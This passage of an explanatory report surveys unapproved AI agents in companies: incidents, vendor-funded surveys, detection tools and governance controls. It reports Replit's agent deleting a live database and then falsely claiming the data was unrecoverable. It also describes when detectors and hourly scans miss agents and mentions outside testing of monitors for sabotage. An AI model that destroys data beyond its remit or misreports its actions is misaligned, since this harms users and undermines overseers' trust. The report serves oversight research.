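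The agent's account of its own actions was also unreliable. It reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. He told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such statements. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves the same caution, since the model generated it afterwards in reply to a question. A log kept by a separate program would be better evidence.

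Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent could only plan. SaaStr thought separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but that Replit still had no way to enforce a complete stop on changes. Replit now documents how its production databases keep live data separate from development data.

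Central adoption would have helped only if it included a review of the agent's access. A company that bought Replit for all its staff that month would have got the same shared database. Still, IT departments routinely separate test data from live data, so a reviewer might well have asked about the shared database.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift was an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, attackers got into Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub as early as March 2025. They later reached Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. Larsen and colleagues, who investigated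 for Google, found that the attackers used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce systems between about 8 and 18 August. The attackers targeted more than 700 Drift customers.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of its own breach. The attackers entered its Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August with the stolen credential. Over the next few days they counted its records, studied how its support team worked and looked up how much data they could request at once. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare's staff later reconstructed it from the remaining logs. They found that the stolen text included 104 Cloudflare access tokens that customers had pasted into support requests.

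Salesloft cancelled the connections to Salesforce on 20 August. Its announcement mentioned a "security issue" but did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected, 11 days after the attackers first got in.

Cloudflare knew that it used Drift and accepted responsibility for having chosen it, but during those 11 days it did not know what the connection had done. The logs recorded much of that activity, but Cloudflare started investigating only after its suppliers told it to.

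Two other victims had already stopped using Drift. Zscaler, a security company, stopped in July for unrelated reasons but planned to keep the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing was still using it. It cancelled the token sooner, when Salesforce alerted it, but by then the theft had been over for a week. Ylonen and colleagues recommended a similar waiting period before removing old SSH keys, which is sensible for avoiding broken processes, but in this case it left the token available to thieves. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* says the company was a former customer and cut off the token only when it learned of the incident.

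Central adoption did not protect these companies. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed the company's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds or thousands of others. Central control over how the token could be used made more difference. Okta, an identity software company, reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that attackers also tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta sells security products and used the incident to promote a new industry standard, but the control that protected it was old and simple. Setting it up took a lot of work, and Okta notes that many cloud services do not offer it.

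The thieves used the tokens directly, and none of these accounts suggests that the chatbot chose a harmful action. The same thing could have happened with any connected cloud service. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that, from late October, attackers also stole tokens from another application that connects to Salesforce. The Drift case is therefore better evidence that agents share the existing problems of cloud subscriptions than that they create new ones.

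### An employee at Vercel clicks "Allow All"

Context.ai's office suite caused trouble for Vercel, a website and application hosting company that had never bought it. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work Google account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's Google settings appear to have let the employee do this, though Context.ai has an interest in saying so because the theft began on its own servers.

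In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired investigators, told one customer and shut down its suite. It learned in April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account and then entered Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then read settings that customers had stored without marking them as sensitive, which could include passwords and keys to the customers' own systems. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, six months after announcing it.

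Vercel probably could not have answered the first question, whether the tool existed in the company. Context.ai did not count Vercel as a customer, so there was no company purchase to prompt a supplier review. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap" rather than a procurement gap. The "Allow All" permissions also gave the suite far more access than most office tasks require.

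Central adoption would probably have prevented this incident. Context.ai says that its product for companies runs in the customer's own environment and that the intrusion did not affect it. Vercel could also have reduced the risk while keeping the employee's tool, either by requiring an administrator to approve new apps or by limiting what those apps could access.

Vercel warned that the theft might affect hundreds of users across many organisations. It published the identifier of Context.ai's Google app so that administrators at other companies could search their organisation's Google account for it and find out whether an employee had connected the app.

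## How much of their agent use organisations can see in 2026

Administrators who read Vercel's notice could search for Context.ai's app by its identifier. Agents that nobody has identified are harder to find, and several companies sell software to find them. Those companies also produced or paid for most of the published figures on how many agents organisations overlook, so it matters who was surveyed and what counted as an agent.

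### Confident companies that keep finding agents

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, surveyed IT and security staff online and received 418 responses. In its report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of respondents said they had high visibility into their organisation's agents, but 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once.

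The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) disclosed in its press release that Token Security financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Token sells software that finds agents and manages their permissions. According to the release's headline, 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents had said only that they discovered at least one during the year, so they knew about it by the time they answered. The question was also broader than the headline, since *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) describes the discovery as an "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT had not known about.

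The 68% and the 82% could both be accurate, although the alliance and Token treat them as a contradiction. The two percentages add up to 150, so at least half of the respondents must have given both answers. Suppose a company's security staff know of 98% of what is running, with an independent 2% chance of missing each item. If the company has 20 agents, the chance that they have missed at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If the question also covers 200 automated workflows, the chance is 1 − 0.98^220, or about 99%. Counting workflows would triple the share of such companies with something to discover, even though their oversight would be no worse.

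The alliance usefully distinguishes between knowing enough to run agents from day to day and being sure that every agent is on the list. A list that includes 98% of agents is plenty for the first purpose but may not be enough for the second, because the missing 2% could include an agent that can change bank details.

The answers also depend on how hard people looked. A company that buys a scanner will probably find something, but one that never searches can accurately report finding nothing even if it has unknown agents. About half of respondents had found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments, where companies also keep ordinary scripts and software bots. Some of these may have been older automation with a model call added.

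The survey also found that 65% of organisations had a security incident involving an agent or workflow in the past year. Of these, 61% reported data exposure, 43% disruption and 35% financial costs. In *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article for Token, Simko (2026) wrote that "one in three enterprises" was reporting financial losses. But the 35% seems to refer only to organisations that had an incident, which would make it about 23% of the whole sample. None of the affected organisations reported an incident without business impact. That is hard to believe if respondents counted every incident, so they may have counted only those that did damage.

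The answers about retiring agents are probably more reliable, because it is easier for people to say whether their company has a procedure than to count what they have missed. Only 21% had a formal process for shutting agents down, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. The General Services Administration had the same weakness with its bots.

### What EMA, Reco and Splunk counted

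Three more reports followed between August and October 2026. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) covered a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) used data from the security company's monitoring platform. Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) drew on a survey of people who build and run IT systems.

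| Report | Who paid, and what it sells | Sample | Headline result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security, software for finding and managing agents | 418 IT and security staff | 82% had found an unknown agent or workflow |
| EMA | Cequence Security, protection for applications and agents | 202 IT and security leaders | 65% had seen an agent act outside its scope |
| Reco | Reco, security software for agents and cloud services | Monitoring data from 62 large enterprises | 80% of AI tools had no IT oversight |
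| Splunk | Splunk, monitoring software owned by Cisco | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | 38% lacked clear ownership for monitoring AI |

EMA's 65% and the alliance's 65% measure different things. EMA's figure combines the 29% of respondents who reported measurable harm from an agent acting outside its scope with the 36% who reported a near miss. All of the organisations in the alliance's 65% reported harm, so the closest comparison is with EMA's 29%. The alliance's question may have covered more kinds of incident, such as the theft of an agent's credentials. The samples also differed. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, EMA surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents.

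TechInformed reports that just over a third of EMA's respondents knew of no case of an agent exceeding its scope, and only 1% were unsure. Yet 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days. Some of those who knew of no case therefore had little basis for ruling one out.

EMA also reported that 47% of organisations could not reliably list all their agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* gives the breakdown: 53% had an automated central inventory, 18% kept one by hand and 28.2% said they had only partial visibility. EMA's 47% includes the organisations that kept an inventory by hand. A manual list may go out of date quickly if a company has hundreds of agents, but it could work well for a dozen.

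Most respondents (94%) were at least "somewhat" confident that their agents did not have too much access, though Cequence's headline omitted the "somewhat". Only 32.7% gave agents the least access their tasks required. The rest gave agents standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others never reviewed. A manager who checks those permissions every month has some reason for confidence. Still, the 32.7% figure is believable, because reusing an existing account is quicker than setting up a restricted one.

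In EMA's survey, 54.5% of respondents said they required every agent to have its own identity and enforced the rule, a better result than one might expect from the history of shared logins. Another 32.2% had the rule but did not enforce it consistently. However, respondents could answer only for the agents they knew about, so the clerk's agent in the accounts team would not have affected their answers.

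Reco's figure measures approval rather than visibility. Lagonsin (2026), in *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*, explains that IT or security had approved 20% of the AI tools Reco observed. Reco's platform had also detected the other 80%, so those companies had at least one way to see them. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* adds that the tools included browser extensions and connectors such as MCP servers. The figure therefore counts every tool equally, whether it corrects grammar or pays suppliers, and whether one person tried it or a whole department uses it.

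Reco also found that 79% of cloud applications in general were approved. This comparison is more informative than the 80% alone because the same company measured both. It suggests that approval procedures have not caught up with AI tools, although the same may have been true of cloud applications when they were new. Reco's figure of 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees applies to small and medium-sized firms, so it presumably comes from data other than the 62 large enterprises.

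Some figures changed as others repeated them. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* that 62% of agents could run commands, read files and send data over the internet. The figure came from Reco, which had examined 500 MCP servers that anyone could download, not agents that companies were running. Reco found that 62% could read files and reach the internet, and about 40% could also run commands.

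Splunk's survey was the largest and came closest to asking who is responsible. Palmer (2026) reported in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* that 38% of respondents had no clearly defined ownership for monitoring AI. For 42%, the main difficulty in monitoring AI was that a different team was responsible for it. This result is more ambiguous, because the company could have clearly assigned ownership to a team other than the respondent's.

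The survey asked some questions about AI in general and others about agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 62% of respondents used agents to diagnose outages, while 56% could not measure the quality of their output. That is a problem, but it is separate from oversight, because a company could have a complete record of its agent's actions and still not know whether the diagnoses were right.

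### How a sponsor can shape an honest survey

A sponsor can influence a survey without falsifying anything, mainly by choosing the subject. The Cloud Security Alliance has run similar surveys for Aembit and Strata, which both sell identity software. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports the result for Aembit in its title. In the Strata survey, only 18% of respondents were "highly confident" that their identity systems could manage agents. Both findings could be accurate, but a company that sells identity software has little reason to pay for a survey on problems it cannot solve.

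The sponsor or researcher also decides which answers to group together. The survey for Strata emphasised highly confident respondents, which made confidence look rare. Cequence combined the somewhat and very confident, which made confidence look almost universal and the gap between belief and practice look wider. The gap would have been smaller if EMA had reported only its most confident respondents.

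Loose definitions of an agent make it harder to tell how many agents organisations have. In the survey for Strata, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between one and 100 agents. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledged that the estimates reflected "confusion" about what counts as an autonomous agent. One company might count each assistant that its staff have customised, while another might count only software that acts without approval, so their answers should not be averaged together.

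Some errors also push the survey figures down. Security departments cannot count agents that nobody has found, and staff may be reluctant to report incidents to a survey. The published percentages may therefore be too low, and we should not simply discount them all by the same amount.

### What employees admit and what their computers contain

Employees can report AI use that their security department never discovered. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, November 2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents, cites a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 48,000 people worldwide. Of the employees, 58% regularly used AI at work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. People usually understate their own rule-breaking, so the true share who broke policy may well be higher than 44%.

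But the study covered all AI use, not just agents. Someone who broke the rules by pasting a paragraph into a chatbot counts towards the 44%, even though no agent was involved. Some of the 61% may have let a manager believe they had written a report themselves, without hiding from the IT department the tool they used, which their employer may have approved.

Scanning computers avoids relying on anyone's memory or honesty. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed, and 43% had two or more AI coding tools. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the scans found 4,524 different server configurations, almost as many as the number of developers who had a server (about 4,900). A short list of popular servers would probably miss many of these,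 although some configurations may be the same server with different settings.

The scans covered developers, who are probably much more likely than accounts clerks to install connectors. The sample also included early users of Snyk's product, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Snyk used the data to support a product launch. A scan also doesn't show whether the developer's employer knew about a connector or had approved it.

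An earlier report, Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), found agent frameworks or MCP servers at about one in four organisations, based on scans of customers' systems in late 2025. The later result counts developers rather than organisations, so the two don't show growth from a quarter to a half. Canale and Soulis also cite Snyk's claim that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI. That figure came from customers using Snyk's discovery product, so it may have the same bias as Cisco's scans of cloud services.

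None of these figures came from a statistics office or a public auditor. For cloud services, inspectors general at least checked federal agencies. Canale and Soulis have proposed a field study to measure how common unapproved agents are among a company's employees, but they have not yet carried it out.

### A model of tools that make more tools

Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved software could start to multiply by itself. An employee with an agent can build a small tool at almost no cost, and some of the scripts that agents leave behind can call a model themselves, so they could create further tools without anyone asking. In their model, the number of unapproved tools changes each month as follows:

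next month's stock = (1 − *d* + *s* × *f*) × current stock + newly made tools

Here *d* is the share of tools that disappear each month, either because the company finds and removes them or people abandon them. *f* is the share of tools that are agentic, and *s* is the number of new tools each agentic tool creates in a month. The last term covers tools that employees make with their agents.

Suppose a company has 100 unapproved tools, 20 of them agentic, and each agentic tool creates a new tool every two months. Then *f* is 0.2, *s* is 0.5, and *s* × *f* is 0.10, so the existing tools create ten more in a month. If the company loses 5% of its tools a month (*d* is 0.05), it ends the month with 105, not counting any that employees made. If it loses 15%, it ends with 95. The stock grows without limit when *s* × *f* is greater than *d*, because each month's larger stock produces a larger increase.

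Canale and Soulis assume that each user of an agent makes half a tool a month. In their version, employees take up agents gradually. If every employee instead starts using one in the first month, and *s* × *f* is 0.10, the number of unapproved tools per employee is:

| Time | 5% disappear each month | 10% disappear | 15% disappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 years | 22.3 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
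| 5 years | 176.8 | 30.0 | 9.5 |

In the last column, the number of tools levels off at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or ten per employee. That is still ten times the level in the paper's example without agents. According to the paper, removing tools is not enough by itself, and companies also need approved alternatives and limits on what agents can create.

Canale and Soulis chose all of these values to illustrate how the model behaves, and they do not claim that any organisation is past the point of unlimited growth. They know of no measurement of *s*, which might be close to zero. They accept that a real organisation would face limits that the model leaves out, such as computing budgets and employees' attention. Most tools would also have no use long before anyone had 177 of them.

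Much of the increase does not depend on *s*. If no tool ever created another and 5% disappeared each month, the stock would still settle at ten per employee (0.5 ÷ 0.05). Easier building alone could therefore cause a large but limited increase, if people really build half a tool each per month, which nobody has established either. If people abandon most small tools when a job ends, *d* could be high, and the stock smaller, without any effort from the company.

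Nolan had budget data for his curve, and his predictions still failed. This model has no data behind its growth rates, so it is better as a guide to what companies should measure than as a forecast. A company could estimate *s* by counting the tools that other tools created in a month without a person's request, but it would first have to find those tools.

### Why an agent looks like an ordinary script

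Canale and Soulis wrote Agent Detector, a free program that can scan a Windows computer every hour to find unapproved agents. Commercial agents are fairly easy to recognise because they leave installed programs and settings folders with known names. A home-made agent is harder to recognise because it may be a few dozen lines of Python, which Windows lists as python.exe like any other Python script.

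Agents are also hard to identify by their behaviour. An agent typically keeps an encrypted connection to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so do programs that download and install software and many administrators' scripts.

The paper explains the problem with a "behavioural twin", a copy of an agent's script in which the address of an ordinary software library replaces that of the AI model. The twin starts the same processes and connects at the same times, but it is not an agent. A detector that considers only processes and connection times receives identical information about both scripts, so it must either flag both and raise a false alarm, or flag neither and miss the agent.

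This argument applies to an agent and a script that behave identically. Real agents may differ from real scripts in subtler ways, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives, and a more sophisticated detector might use these differences. Canale and Soulis tested only simple behavioural rules. Their own program first checks whether a script is connected to a known AI service, using a list of 184 addresses and address ranges, and then checks whether it also runs commands.

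The detector's test ran five times on one computer and covered 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that were not agents, and nine ordinary workloads. The synthetic agents mostly contacted real AI services with an invalid key, so no model replied, and most also ran harmless commands. The ordinary workloads included three behavioural twins and five common developer tasks. The table counts a program as flagged if the detector caught it in most of the five runs.

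| Method | Agents flagged, out of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, out of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| A script with an encrypted connection that runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection that runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector also flagged the three AI components, one of which was a connector running without an agent. The authors counted these components separately, but a survey with a looser definition might have counted them as agents.

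The perfect score overstates how well the program would work in a company. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs, and in a repeat test with administrator rights, the program caught 11. Faults in the program had also been corrected after earlier results, so five of the cases were no longer fair tests. Even without that problem, a score of 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

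Agent Detector missed the agent in each of three further trials designed to find its limits. One agent reached its model through an unfamiliar intermediary, one ran for only five seconds, and one ran inside a Linux system on the Windows computer.

### What an hourly scan misses

Most of the synthetic agents stayed connected all the time. One test used a more realistic pattern, in which the agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. The detector scanned the computer 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. The agent was connected during 18 of the scans, and the detector reported it in 15 of the 40, a little more than one in three.

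If the clerk's agent worked like this all day, hourly scans would probably find it by the evening. Each scan would have a 15-in-40 chance of detecting it, so the chance of eight in a row missing it is about 2%. If the agent worked for only ten minutes a day, an hourly scan would have a one-in-six chance of falling within those ten minutes. The chance of detection would then be about 6% a day, and a little over 70% in a month of 20 working days. This assumes random timing. An agent that always runs at five past nine might never coincide with a scan.

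Some connections are hard to identify even when a scan catches them. A program looks up the name of an AI service to get its numerical address, and Windows stores the name for a few minutes at most. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that only its service uses, so the address is enough to identify it. Several other providers share addresses with unrelated websites, so a scan also needs the name. In the paper's test, agents stayed connected to four of these providers for six minutes while a scan ran every 15 seconds. The connection could be identified in 168 of 288 scans, and never after the first five minutes, although the agents were still connected. An hourly scan would usually fail to identify an agent that opened one such connection in the morning and kept it open.

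Agent Detector also excludes connections from web browsers and cannot detect agents that run entirely on a supplier's servers, so it would probably have missed the Vercel employee's use of Context.ai.

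## Which earlier controls are being applied to agents

A company can control the agents it knows about even if it has not found them all. Suppliers, researchers and officials recommend seven main controls, and each has an earlier version. The surveys from 2026 give a rough idea of how many companies already use them with agents:

| Control | Earlier version | Use with agents in 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
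| Register | Year 2000 lists, banks' model inventories | 53% had an automated inventory, 18% a manual one | EMA |
| Named owner | Bot custodians | 38% had no clear owner for monitoring AI | Splunk |
| Separate identity | Separate accounts for software bots | 54.5% required one for every agent and enforced the rule | EMA |
| Narrow, expiring permissions | ERP roles, restricted SSH keys | 32.7% gave agents the least access their tasks required | EMA |
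| Action log | ERP transaction logs | 46% could not easily produce a full 30-day record for an agent | EMA |
| Retirement | Closing leavers' accounts | 21% had a formal process | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Approval of sensitive actions | A manager's release of payments | Payables Agent drafts invoices for a person to review | Microsoft |

Vendors of related software paid for all three surveys.

### A register of agents

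An agent register is an inventory of agents. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes that small and medium-sized companies also write a one-page "agent charter" for each agent, covering its users, data sources, allowed and forbidden actions, human owner and shutdown procedure. For the clerk's agent in the accounts team, the charter might allow it to read the invoice mailbox and draft changes to supplier records, but forbid it to release payments. The charter would give the company much more information than COSO's sample entry, which has no line for permissions. Koch and Wellbrock have not tested it in a company.

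Companies can also buy registers of agents. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) lists products from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon's cloud business that record agents, give them identities or check their actions. Google's platform includes a register of agents, and Microsoft sells Agent 365 as a central place to manage them. Sure describes these products as fragmented, so a company with agents on three platforms may have three registers, and a script on a clerk's computer may be missing from all of them.

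Banks' model inventories are the closest precedent in design, but the US government offers better evidence of how well large organisations keep such lists. An executive order of December 2020 first required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Congress later wrote this requirement into law, and auditors have checked the inventories.

### What auditors found in federal AI inventories

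The inventories list "use cases", which are applications of AI to particular tasks. Many are predictive models or transcription tools rather than agents, so the inventories show whether an organisation can keep a list of its AI at all. Agents are probably harder to list, since staff can create them more quickly.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed 23 agencies, of which 20 had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every entry. According to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*, nine agencies did not follow the instructions for describing each project's stage, which affected 151 entries. Four agencies listed some uses twice, and the Departments of State and Homeland Security listed things they later decided were not AI. GAO told all 15 agencies with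 faulty inventories to correct them. Homeland Security responded by submitting its next inventory, but GAO still found gaps in it.

This audit mostly checked what agencies had recorded, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), also looked for AI missing from the records. The IRS had 126 active uses in its internal inventory in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in August 2022. GAO found problems in 62 entries, about half the total. More than a quarter of all entries omitted the AI's expected benefit to the agency, and nearly a tenth omitted its status or stage of development.

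Some tools were not on the list. The agency's criminal investigators used several AI tools from contractors to gather online information for building cases. A contractor called ID.me also used AI to verify taxpayers' identities. The officials responsible for the missing entries knew the IRS had rules for AI but did not realise they covered contractors' tools. The written policy required staff to report all AI but did not explicitly mention contracts. The IRS published a more detailed policy in February 2026.

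Other entries were added late. The IRS started work in November 2022 on AI to identify employees who might be security threats, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. Forty-three uses that began before August 2022 did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Officials attributed some delays to changing requirements and the time needed to tell staff about them. A company with similar delays could discover the clerk's agent only after the clerk had left.

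The IRS suspended its checks of entries in early 2025 after staff cuts. The checks had taken a long time because the governance team had to meet the people responsible for each tool. After the suspension, the team began accepting entries that gave little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it preferred a partial entry to none. This was a reasonable way to find out which tools existed, but it didn't establish what each tool did. GAO suggested requiring the key details on the submission form, which would leave staff with fewer gaps to follow up on.

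GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what to count. One entry covered both a tool that translated program code into another language and a chatbot that answered questions about the code. The IRS counted them as one use because both tools served the same workflow. GAO wanted two entries because the tools worked independently and had different risks. A company listing its agents will face the same problem, for example when deciding whether an agent and its temporary helpers need separate entries.

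The Small Business Administration did worse, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report published in May. The agency released its first inventory only in March 2026. Officials could not determine why it had not published one earlier, because the responsible staff had changed and there was too little documentation.

### The inventories after 2023

The federal list of AI uses has grown quickly. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the inventories, published 3,611 uses for 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports an annual increase of 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%. They used different totals for 2024. The initial count was about 1,700, but several agencies had missed the deadline, and FedScoop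 reports that an updated list had 2,133.

Part of the increase came from better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase over the updated total. NASA told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much, and that it was now including research projects it had previously left out. A register can therefore grow because an organisation is using more AI or because it is listing more of what it already had.

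Federal agencies' lists of their AI uses often lack required details. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the "high-impact" uses in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. A use is high-impact if AI is the principal basis for important decisions or actions. Some agencies also failed to give each use a permanent identifier. Brookings matched uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name, and could match just over 1,000, about half of the 2024 total. Many of the others had probably ended, but without an identifier, a renamed project looks like one project that ended and another that began.

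OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also lets agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. This keeps the list manageable because these tools are so common. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. However, a single entry for a chatbot may reveal little about how each office uses it. The public list also omits the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence agencies.

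The number of agencies reporting rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, so a legal duty and repeated publication seem to produce longer lists. The evidence on their accuracy is much less encouraging. Private companies may keep better or worse lists, but most have no outside auditor checking for missing entries.

### A named owner

Koch and Wellbrock want every agent to have a business owner and a technical owner. The General Services Administration's earlier experience with bots shows that naming someone is not enough. The agency named custodians for its bots but did not give them access to the logs they were supposed to review.

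*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about responsibility within teams of agents. In the experiment, agents had to build a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

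The agents could not meet both the safety and cost goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to catch 95% of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the total cost would be 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The researchers could therefore measure how far the agents favoured safety over cost.

Researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. They usually ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two.

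Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coding agent tended to stick to its own part of the program. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the complete program less often than the single agent did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

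The researchers then tried several ways to assign responsibility. In one, the project manager made one of the eight coding agents responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed it to change any file. Teams with this "safety lead" caught about 26 percentage points more sepsis cases than ordinary teams, averaged across five models, though the results were uneven with two of them. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and made it more reliable. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring agents to report concerns to the project manager.

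The safety lead was less effective in a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. It helped consistently only when the team also had the written specification, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent "ethics lead" improved the results with Opus 4.1, a model that had shown a clear gap.

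This is only indirect evidence about human owners, because the safety lead was an AI agent in the simulated team. It worked on the program throughout the run, whereas a human owner may be responsible for forty agents and have another job. The experiment also used only Anthropic's models. Still, the safety lead was responsible for the whole program and had the authority to change it. People in charge of software often have only the responsibility or only the authority, as in the accounts team. The "everyone is responsible" arrangement also failed, which is a reason to name one person rather than the whole team.

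### A separate identity

Koch and Wellbrock advise against running agents through shared service accounts, or permanently under a person's login. The experience of Alstom's workshop supports this advice, because shared logins there made the names in the log unreliable. But companies also need a list of the separate accounts, and most of the security plans in the bot audit had no such list.

Creating accounts by hand works for an agent that runs for a year, but not for a helper agent that exists for three minutes. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes an automatic method in which the company's platform checks facts the agent cannot choose for itself, such as where it is running and under which service account. The platform then issues a credential that expires within minutes. The agent presents this credential when it connects to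 another system, so it cannot simply claim to be a different agent.

Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is building this system and running it in private pilots. They say they have no measurements of how well it works across companies. The approach is plausible because other software already uses similar identities, but it covers only programs that run on a platform the company controls.

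### Permissions that expire

The strongest precedents for limiting agents are controls that another system enforces, such as restricted SSH keys and Okta's rule about network addresses. Replit's agent had instructions but no control of this kind.

Agents also need limits on the details of an action. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that giving an agent access to a payment system does not determine which payments it may make. In their design, a separate program checks the details of each action against the company's rules before the agent can proceed. For example, the program might let the clerk's agent prepare a payment to an account that someone has confirmed by telephone, but block one to an account that changed yesterday.

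These checks delay every action, and if the checking program breaks down, it blocks everything, including legitimate work. A fault in the checker could therefore stop all supplier payments at a company that relies on agents to make them.

Expiry limits how long a stolen or forgotten credential is useful only if something checks whether the agent should still have it before renewing it. A credential that renews automatically, as OAuth tokens often do, is in practice permanent.

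Even a short-lived credential may last too long in an emergency. If the credential expires after ten minutes and the agent acts every five seconds, the agent could take 120 more actions before it stops. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore include a kill switch that their system checks before every action, so once someone triggers it, the agent stops the next time it tries to act.

### Logs that someone else can check

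ERP logs are a strong precedent for agent logs when they are switched on and the names in them are correct. That benefit was lost when Birmingham's audit trail was missing and when the bot custodians had no access to their bots' logs. An agent's log should name the agent and the person it was working for, and should also record the rule that allowed each action.

A company may also have to prove that nobody has changed the log. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, each entry contains a code calculated from the entries before it, and the system signs the entry with a secret key. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. Customers can export the records and check them with an independent tool.

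Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that the protection has limits. Someone with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again, although anyone with an earlier export could detect the change. The records may also be genuine but incomplete. The developers fixed a mistake in how their exports reported completeness, and now treat an export as incomplete unless the software can establish that it is complete.

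AI developers use separate models to read the logs of their internal agents and flag suspicious activity for people to examine. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks and found weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. None of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. Most companies have far less expertise in agents than Anthropic, so they have at least as much reason to have outsiders test their monitoring.

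### Retirement

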